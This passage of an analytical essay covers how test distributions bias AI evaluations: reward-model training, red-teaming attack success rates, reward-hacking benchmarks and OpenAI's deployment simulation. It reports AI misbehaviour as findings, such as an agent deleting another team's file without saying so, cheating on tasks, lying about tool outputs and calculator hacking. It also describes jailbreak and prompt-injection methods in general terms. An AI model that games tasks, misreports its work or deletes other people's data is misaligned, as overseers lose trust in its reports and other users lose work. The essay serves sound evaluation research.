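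Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning has this weakness in general: adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores. Their remedy represents responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weights each response by the share of the space nearer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the response at (1,1) is added at (0.9,1), the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the responses at (0,0) and (1,0) fall only to 0.34 and 0.24.

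Procaccia and colleagues tested this on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance scored highest on average, but descriptions about art did once clones were added to the dataset. With the weighted method, adding clones hardly changed the averages. The researchers built this example to illustrate the problem and say it doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

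The weights remove the influence of accidental repetition, but somebody still has to choose the space and the measure of similarity. The weighted method approximates what standard training would find if comparisons were spread evenly over the space. In the three-response case, b would win if the region around c covered more than a fifth of the space, and a would win if it covered less. In the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues got similar results with several choices of space, which is encouraging, but they tested only one prompt.

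Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes fit the same Bradley–Terry model, but they compare whole chatbots instead of single responses. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulates a developer entering a second copy of a model. On some leaderboards, including the coding one, the higher-ranked copy of certain models finished about eight places higher on average than the model would have alone. The gain was much smaller on the general text leaderboard. Part of the gain is luck, because the measure takes the better of two results.

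### What a poor choice of pool can cost users

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how far training on comparisons can fall short of the highest achievable average user satisfaction. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so choices follow utilities more reliably when β is higher. With β = 5, a user picks the better of two responses 99.3% of the time if their utilities are 1 and 0, and 73% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.2. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

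Some loss is unavoidable. A person who cares five times as much about a choice isn't five times as likely to choose correctly, so a strongly felt minority view can look the same in the data as a weakly felt majority view. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Standard reward learning can do worse, but if the policy may move as far as it likes, its distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4.

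In practice, developers keep the policy close to the original model, and then the pool matters far more. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three responses and a small minority of users. With β = 5, it could look like this:

| | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
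| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose that c makes up 99% of the candidate pool, perhaps because another model wrote most of it, and a and b make up 0.5% each. Nearly every comparison involving a or b is then against c. Thanks to the minority, b wins 3.6% of the time, while a wins only 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though users shown both choose a 71% of the time. Users rarely see that pair, which makes up only about one in 400 comparisons between different responses.

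This does no harm if the policy can learn to write c. But suppose the original model writes a and b about equally often and almost never writes c, and the limit on how far training can move the policy keeps c rare. Training then shifts the policy to b, and average utility ends up near 0.03, although 0.194 was achievable. The cause is the mismatch between the pool and the policy, as it was for the reward models trained on other models' responses instead of Pythia's.

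Nash learning from human feedback avoids this loss. It trains a policy whose responses win as often as possible against those of the strongest rival policy, within the same limit on movement, rather than reducing preferences to one score per response. In the example, it would choose a, which beats b directly. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, whatever pool the comparisons come from.

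That guarantee assumes enough data on every pair, which takes a lot of data when some pairs are rare. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies can still change the result of Nash learning. The guarantee also covers only the average user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a policy can meet it while serving some groups badly.

### Letting the policy supply the pool

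A developer could avoid the mismatch by having the policy write the candidate responses itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can then be. Chen and colleagues model repeated rounds of this, in which each round's policy supplies some of the responses for the next. The developer chooses how much of the pool comes from the current policy, how far the reference model moves towards that policy, and how strongly each round of training changes the policy.

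If majority preferences run in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, the policy can keep cycling among the three responses. If preferences instead have the kind of consistent order that makes the ranking independent of the pool, the policy can concentrate on the top response until it writes little else. This collapse is certain when the reference model always equals the latest policy, and Chen and colleagues prove that starting from a more varied model won't prevent it. A fixed reference model, gentler training and a larger share of outside responses make both problems less likely.

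Chen and colleagues simulated these dynamics with scores from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings, and found both patterns. Preferences were circular in 118 sets of four responses and had a consistent order in 4,924. The circular preferences arose partly because the researchers picked a quality, such as helpfulness or clarity, at random for each pair, but real annotators who weigh several qualities could produce them in the same way.

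### Getting a wider range of responses

Annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular answers, the dataset will contain no evidence that anyone wanted one that drew on faith.

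To see how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries. For each of 60 everyday prompts, participants chose among an ordinary model response and three that the researchers prepared to express different values. Most prompts concerned two contrasts that account for much of the variation in values around the world: traditional versus secular values, and security ("survival") versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. The English responses of 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

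Developers usually get several candidate responses by sampling a model repeatedly, but these responses seldom express different values. Zhang and colleagues instead ask a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The table shows how often a set of four contained at least one response expressing a given value.

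| Value | Separate samples | Negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

They then tested whether the wider range helps training. Using PRISM's prompts, they had a GPT-4o judge choose the response that best expressed a given value, and trained models on those choices. The same judge then compared each trained model with its original version. With separately sampled responses, the trained models won little more than half the time, even when the responses came from PRISM's 21 different models. With negatively correlated samples from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the data and graded the results, the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences from the negatively correlated samples, but not whether people would be happier with the trained models.

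Negatively correlated sampling solves the problem of missing options, but designers still have to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. In the Borda calculation, each response's score depends on its rivals, so adding traditional responses to the pool also changes how secular ones compare with each other. Gölz and colleagues prove that standard reward learning has no limit on its distortion when the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, and negatively correlated sampling deliberately makes them dependent. This is a worst-case result, and nobody has shown that Community Alignment comes near it, but a developer who uses the data to fit a single reward for everyone has reason to check. Training a separate reward for each group would avoid averaging across groups.

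### What held-out accuracy inherits

Developers usually test a reward model on a random part of the dataset set aside before training. This shows whether the model has learned more than the individual examples. But the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, the same models write the responses, and the same kinds of people judge them, so developers can't use the score to detect a problem with any of those choices.

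In Anthropic's 2022 data, annotators judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons and how often it preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot respond in ways it was trained to avoid.

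| Training data | Accuracy on held-out helpfulness data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmless half | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both halves | 68.2% | 25.1% |

A developer who trained and tested a reward model only on the helpful half would see the best accuracy in the table and no sign that the model does worse than chance on jailbreaks. The model trained on harmlessness is the safest of the three but is useless for judging helpfulness.

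Held-out accuracy can also miss an error in ranking the responses that the policy will write. In the example with the 3% minority, a reward model that correctly ranks a above b would score 96.5% on held-out comparisons, and one that ranks b above a would score 96.4%. The first would lead to more than six times the average utility of the second.

A more careful split can test one choice at a time. Holding out all the judgements from some annotators tests whether the reward model works for other people from the same pool, and PRISM and Community Alignment record enough about each annotator to hold out a whole country. PERSONA sets aside 868 prompts that are not in its training data, but they passed through the same filter, and GPT-4 again wrote and judged the responses. To test anything the designers left out, such as a language or a kind of request, a developer needs new data. RewardBench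 2 includes prompts and responses from elsewhere, but its creators chose those too.

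## What red-teaming samples when it looks for failures

Red-teaming means testing a system with inputs that the testers expect to make it fail. Red-teamers might try to get weapons advice out of a chatbot, or trick an agent into posting a password online. These inputs deliberately differ from ordinary use. The usual result is an attack success rate, averaged over the inputs the red-teamers chose.

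### Where the attacks come from

The simplest source of test prompts is a fixed list of harmful requests. Kaur describes AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400) as the most widely cited. Anyone can repeat such a test on a new model, but the people who compile the list decide which harms to include and how much weight each gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another published list, which has ten prompts for each of 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. Each category has the same weight in the overall rate, however common or dangerous such requests are.

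Some prompts on that list are hardly harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. If a model answers nine out of ten harmless prompts in one category, those answers add 5.6 percentage points to its attack success rate.

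People can invent attacks that are on no list and change their approach when one fails. Some organisers let testers choose their goals, while others set the goals and leave the methods open. *UK AISI × Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* (Gray Swan, 2025) describes a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The organisers set 44 harmful behaviours for participants to elicit from 22 anonymous models, and awarded $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Prizes for successful attacks give people a reason to repeat what worked before, so a contest's attempts may cluster around a few promising methods.

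Testers can also automate the search. With Anthropic's tool Petri, a researcher writes a seed, a short description of a scenario to explore. An auditor model expands the seed into a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the result. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists deception, help with misuse, subversion of oversight and self-preservation among Petri's targets.

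People choose Petri's seeds, and the auditor generates the messages, partly in response to the tested model's replies. Two models that start from the same seed can therefore end up in very different conversations. Replacing the auditor with a newer model changes the test distribution even if the seeds stay the same. This may matter less for ranking models than for measuring rates, since Sheahan and Carroll found that Petri's ranking of 11 models nearly matched one based on public chat data.

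Testers also reuse attacks from one of these sources in another. Gray Swan takes attacks for its tests from its public contests (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*) and trains an automated attacker on the contestants' strategies (*The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*). Reusing attacks can bias a comparison between models. Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models. Suppose testers collect attacks that broke model A and try them on both A and B. A will fail on nearly all of them and B on perhaps a third. If the testers had instead collected attacks that broke B, B would have looked like the weaker model.

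### Four choices inside one rate

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, as its name suggests. One goal might be to get a guide to making a phishing website. To calculate the rate, an evaluator must choose the goals, the methods of attack, the number of attempts at each goal, and a judge (a person or a program) to decide what counts as success. Two rates are comparable as measures of safety only if all four match.

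Let Q(g) be the weight of goal g, and p(g) the chance that a single attempt at it succeeds, which depends on both the model and the method. If the attempts are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the attack success rate with K attempts per goal is

ASR(K) = Σ Q(g) [1 − (1 − p(g))^K].

Allowing more attempts is enough to raise this rate. In the table, model C has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at every goal. Model D always fails on one goal in a hundred and never on the others.

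| Attempts per goal | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 1% |

The models tie on a single attempt, but C looks 98 times as bad after 392 attempts. The comparison after 392 attempts is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the single-attempt comparison is more relevant if the system locks people out after one bad request.

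A published comparison of two attack methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat sampled far more responses for one method than for the other. The first method, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, had a success rate of 31% based on one response per request. The second, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%, but it drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

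They repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the models' choices became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but over 49 attempts the small chances added up.

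Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat the list of 160 prompts undisguised, trying each one 50 times with highly random sampling. They got at least one successful response for 83% of the prompts. The list's creators had reported 31% for a single attempt and 88% for the best of the elaborate attacks they tested. Differences in the judge and the settings may explain some of the rise from 31% to 83%. Still, if an attack's success rate comes from the best of 50 attempts, its inventors should show that it beats asking the plain question 50 times.

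A report can also confuse prompts with responses. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which records harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from about 0.2%, if each of the four prompts drew one, to about 1.2%, if each drew five. The model card omits this share, which would be more useful to users because they receive responses.

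### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability a. If the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will average

ta + f(1 − a).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. The systems are equally safe, but their measured attack success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about each. For the first system, it recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%.

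In a published study, two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Using the same judge for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and evaluators need to check the judge's accuracy on each model separately.

Counting failed attacks as successes matters most when real successes are rare. If an attack succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but also labels 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.1%. More than nine in ten of the reported successes will be mistakes.

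### Several rates from one contest

In Gray Swan's totals for the spring 2025 contest, 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou, in a talk that appears to cover the same contest, reports one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%, and a 100% attack success rate. These figures can all be correct. The 100% figure presumably means that every agent eventually broke, so it is a poor measure of how often an attack works.

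Towards AI's *actual status of ai agents safety in short not good* breaks the results down by type of goal. Attackers succeeded 17.1% of the time when they sought confidential information, 15.9% for prohibited actions, 8.9% for prohibited information and 7.0% when they set the agent's objectives against each other. All four rates are above 3.4%, so they can't be shares of the same 1.8 million attempts, but they show how much the choice of goals affects the average. If the types were weighted equally, the average would be 12.2% for all four, 16.5% for only the first two and 8.0% for only the last two.

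The break rate also depends on who takes part. In more recent Arena figures from Gray Swan's tracker, 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 of them broke a model. If the rest sent half the messages, the successful ones had a break rate of about 5.5%. The drop from 3.4% to 2.8% since 2025 isn't clear evidence of progress in safety, because both the models and the contest had changed.

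### How far the lists are from ordinary requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to measure how closely the two benchmarks resemble real use. Kaur scored similarity in two ways, using the words that appear and a neural network that represents meaning.

| Average similarity | Word-based | Neural network |
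|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either method, benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to each other as they are to real queries. Some of this gap may just reflect the variety of ordinary use. Requests for help with crimes have a lot in common, but a recipe question and a request to fix code may differ from each other as much as either differs from a benchmark prompt.

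Kaur also compared the collections as whole distributions, which partly addresses this problem, and again found that the benchmarks were separate from ordinary use. By these measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Switching from one benchmark to the other may therefore change the test distribution about as much as switching to ordinary chat.

The comparison doesn't measure how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. Attacks should look unlike ordinary conversation, so AdvBench could be far from everyday requests but close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check the benchmarks against, and thinks building one should take priority over extending the existing lists.

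### Twenty-five chances to cheat

Testers can also look for failures by giving a model a task it could complete by cheating, without attacking it. Gray Swan does this in the reward-hacking test on its tracker, which it launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task where an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

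Gray Swan tested 20 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's researchers write its tests, and they keep the items private so developers don't train on them. According to Faisal, this test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. The company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

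Gray Swan calls the score a mean of the 25 scenarios, which implies that each has 4% of the weight. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The 4.1% for the two Claude models could reflect either pattern. A business could deal with the first pattern by keeping the model away from one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second.

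Weighting scenarios equally also weights environments unequally, because 25 scenarios can't be divided evenly among 11 environments. Equal weights don't reflect how often users assign each kind of task or how much damage cheating would do. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a company could recalculate the average with weights that fit its own work.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar scores is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's score is just above that range. The ranking also depends on the kind of failure. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

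A small change in a scenario's wording can take a model from always cheating to never cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. After Hoang added that "your own ability" meant what the model could work out for itself, it didn't use the program in any of five games. Hoang argues that the original wording could reasonably be read as allowing the program, in which case using it wasn't cheating. If a model scored 0.8% over 25 scenarios, adding one in which it always cheated would raise its score to 4.6%.

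UK AISI also measured cheating in cybersecurity tests in 2026. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because another AI model checked the records and may have missed some cases. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in these tests, the reverse of the order at the top of Gray Swan's table. The results don't contradict each other, because the institute tested earlier models on different tasks.

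To forecast cheating in real use from the tracker, we'd also need to know how many real tasks offer a similar opportunity. If one in 50 did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took it as often as in the test, the model would cheat on about 1.3% of all tasks. If half did, it would cheat on about 31%. User reports can't supply this number. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and classes 217 of them as reward hacking. It has no count of the tasks that went well, and people can't report cheating they never noticed.

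Some people read the score as a warning about more serious situations, as in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. That research makes the connection plausible, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous a model that scores 8% is than one that scores 4%.

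### Rare failures and attackers who adapt

One reason to test unrepresentative inputs is that some failures are too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary use. Suppose a model fails in one ordinary conversation in a million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would miss the failure about nine times in ten, but a service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily. A red-teamer who suspects the weakness can test for it directly. One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail this way, however unusual the input. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red-teaming but criticize comparisons between rates.

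Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Zou argues that fixed tests give a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt to the model. In a contest that Gray Swan reported in March 2026, 464 people launched more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 leading models. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, none of the models resisted every attack, though some might have resisted every attack on a fixed list.

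Defenders can also learn how much work an attack takes. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six attempts on Nemotron, or 231 on Terra, for an even chance of success. Both models can be broken, but a limit on repeated attempts would protect Terra much better. These estimates are rough, because real attempts aren't independent. Kaur notes that when an expert makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each one in light of the last, they count as a single trial.

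Despite these advantages, even a perfectly measured red-team rate describes only what happens when particular people attack in particular ways. Forecasting real-world failures would also require estimating how many users will attack, what they'll want, how skilled they'll be and when they'll give up. Contestants work for prizes under the organiser's rules, while a criminal might lose interest after two refusals or spend a month on one target. Testing on prompts that caused trouble in the past, such as OpenAI's challenging prompts, may not even show whether a problem is growing.

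Attack success rates on a fixed list also become less informative once developers train against the list. A model can learn to refuse familiar wordings without learning to avoid the harm, and its rate will fall even if new wordings still work. Kaur therefore recommends that evaluators also report success rates for kinds of attack that weren't on the list, and the gap between the two sets of rates.

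## Testing on a sample of real conversations

Red-team results can't forecast failures in ordinary use, but a developer whose chatbot already has users can test on the conversations people are having with it now. OpenAI does this with Deployment Simulation, a method it published in June 2026. The aim is to bring the test distribution Q as close as possible to the deployment distribution P. OpenAI also measured the real failure rates after release, so the forecasts can be checked against them.

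### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They delete everything after each chosen message, including GPT-5.2's reply. GPT-5.4 then writes its own reply, which no user sees, in a set-up that imitates ChatGPT.

An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They write grading instructions for each kind and freeze them. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies the instructions to every reply, and the share it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast. Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate when model X answers conversations that people had with model Y, so r(5.4 → 5.2) is the forecast for GPT-5.4.

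After release, the researchers run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the resulting rate with the forecast. Unlike an attack success rate, such a forecast can turn out to be wrong.

The audit's one success was in hindsight. GPT-5.1 had a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations and found that their audit would have caught the habit before release, even though it was new with that model. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common failure. An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new.

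OpenAI also looks for unknown failures using a method that needs real users. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assess whether the model had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one of them, ChatGPT had promised to keep working in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. This search works only after release, because a replay stops at the model's reply, before any user can react. It also over-represents conversations that went badly, which helps find failures but means the sample can't be used to estimate how common they are.

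### Representative of which users

Sampling messages uniformly gives heavy users more weight, which is right for predicting how many bad replies ChatGPT will produce, but not how many people will receive one. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, and bad replies fall at random, someone who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one, compared with 1% for someone who sends ten.

The exclusions matter more. The sample leaves out traffic such as enterprise chats, coding work and conversations with attachments. If that traffic made up 40% of all use and had three times the failure rate of the rest, the overall failure rate would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 times the rate in the sample. The check after release couldn't detect this gap, because Williams and colleagues apply the same exclusions to the real conversations. A forecast can match the measured rate exactly and still be far from the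 rate across all of OpenAI's products.

The check can also miss mistakes by the grader. If GPT-5 Thinking misses half of all harassing replies, it will probably miss about half in both the replay and real use, and the two rates will agree.

The sampling unit may also have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes sampling uniformly among conversations and regenerating the last reply in each. If that wording is exact, a conversation with fifty messages now counts no more than one with a single message, though OpenAI still gives its forecasts per 100,000 turns. Sampling conversations this way gives the same rate as sampling turns only if last replies, and replies in short conversations, are no better or worse than others.

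### What the forecasts had to beat

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or shirking, such as inventing a tool's output, falsely claiming to have finished a task, or asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the work.

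Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but later made the replay more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release. The new forecasts are the main ones, and they were blind because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that every rate will be the same as for the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, the set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The paper describes this set as an input to launch decisions, and the set covers nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content.

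Models fail on Challenging Prompts far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content on 21% of the relevant prompts, but in only 0.063% of its replies in real conversations. OpenAI warns readers not to treat failure rates on Challenging Prompts as failure rates in ordinary use. The prompts might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, but they cover the weak points of older models, and a new model may have different ones.

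A few odd prompts can also change the score. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that the share of acceptable replies on hate had fallen from 94.3% to 86.8%. It investigated and found that the model had been translating hateful text at users' request, which OpenAI's policies allow.

### Up or down?

Williams and colleagues predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing the old and new models' simulated rates. They could check the predictions from both the simulation and Challenging Prompts in 27 cases, one for each of nine categories at each of three changes of model.

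| Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Real rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The top row gives the 92% and 54% that OpenAI quotes most prominently. For violent wrongdoing, the older method got the direction of change wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3.

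But the gap between 92% and 54% overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six mistakes by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt and the researchers counted ties as wrong. A tie is a real weakness in a test, since it gives the developer no information. But the simulation's three correct answers on extremism are also fragile, because each time it forecast about 1.3 cases per 100,000, or two or three in a sample of 200,000 replies.

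The top row also depends on hindsight, because a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know which rates will change by at least 1.5 times. The bottom row is closer to the accuracy the developer can expect, with the simulation right 74% of the time and Challenging Prompts 59%. Large changes matter most, and the simulation seems better at catching them, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because there are only 13 cases from three releases.

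### How close the rates were

Predicting the rate itself is harder. This table compares some forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the real rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
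| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, where the real rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of it. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, where it was 21 times too low. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected calculator hacking to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

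Over all the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the real rate is 10, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors are roughly ten times bigger. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is unsurprising, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and they stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

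They had registered a stricter test. If a forecast gives a category the rate p, and the grader later marks K replies out of N, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is smallest when p equals the real rate. They then averaged the penalties over the categories. The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Their test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

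This average doesn't treat the categories equally, although it appears to, because a given percentage error adds more to it in a common category than in a rare one. In units of 10⁻⁴, fabricated facts added 10.0 to the simulation's total error relative to the no-change forecast, calculator hacking added 5.7, and lying about tools subtracted 9.7. The other seventeen categories almost cancelled out, adding about 0.5, so the simulation did slightly worse overall. If we instead give every category the same weight and take the geometric mean of the errors, the simulation did slightly better. It was wrong by a factor of 1.75, compared with 1.80 for the no-change forecast.

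The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the eleven categories whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine whose rate changed less. However, a no-change forecast can never give a developer warning of a rise. A simulation that does as well on average and sometimes detects a large rise is more useful, provided that the developer can tell its correct warnings from its false alarms.

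The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). To turn scores on those prompts into real rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 had failed on none of the prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. Williams and colleagues don't treat the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed, because they found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the real rates. They also corrected a mistyped rate for fabricated facts, which had made the simulation look better than it was compared with the no-change forecast.

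### An imperfect copy of ChatGPT

A forecast can fail because users send different messages after the release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce ChatGPT faithfully. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had users of its own and replayed those conversations with GPT-5.4. Then

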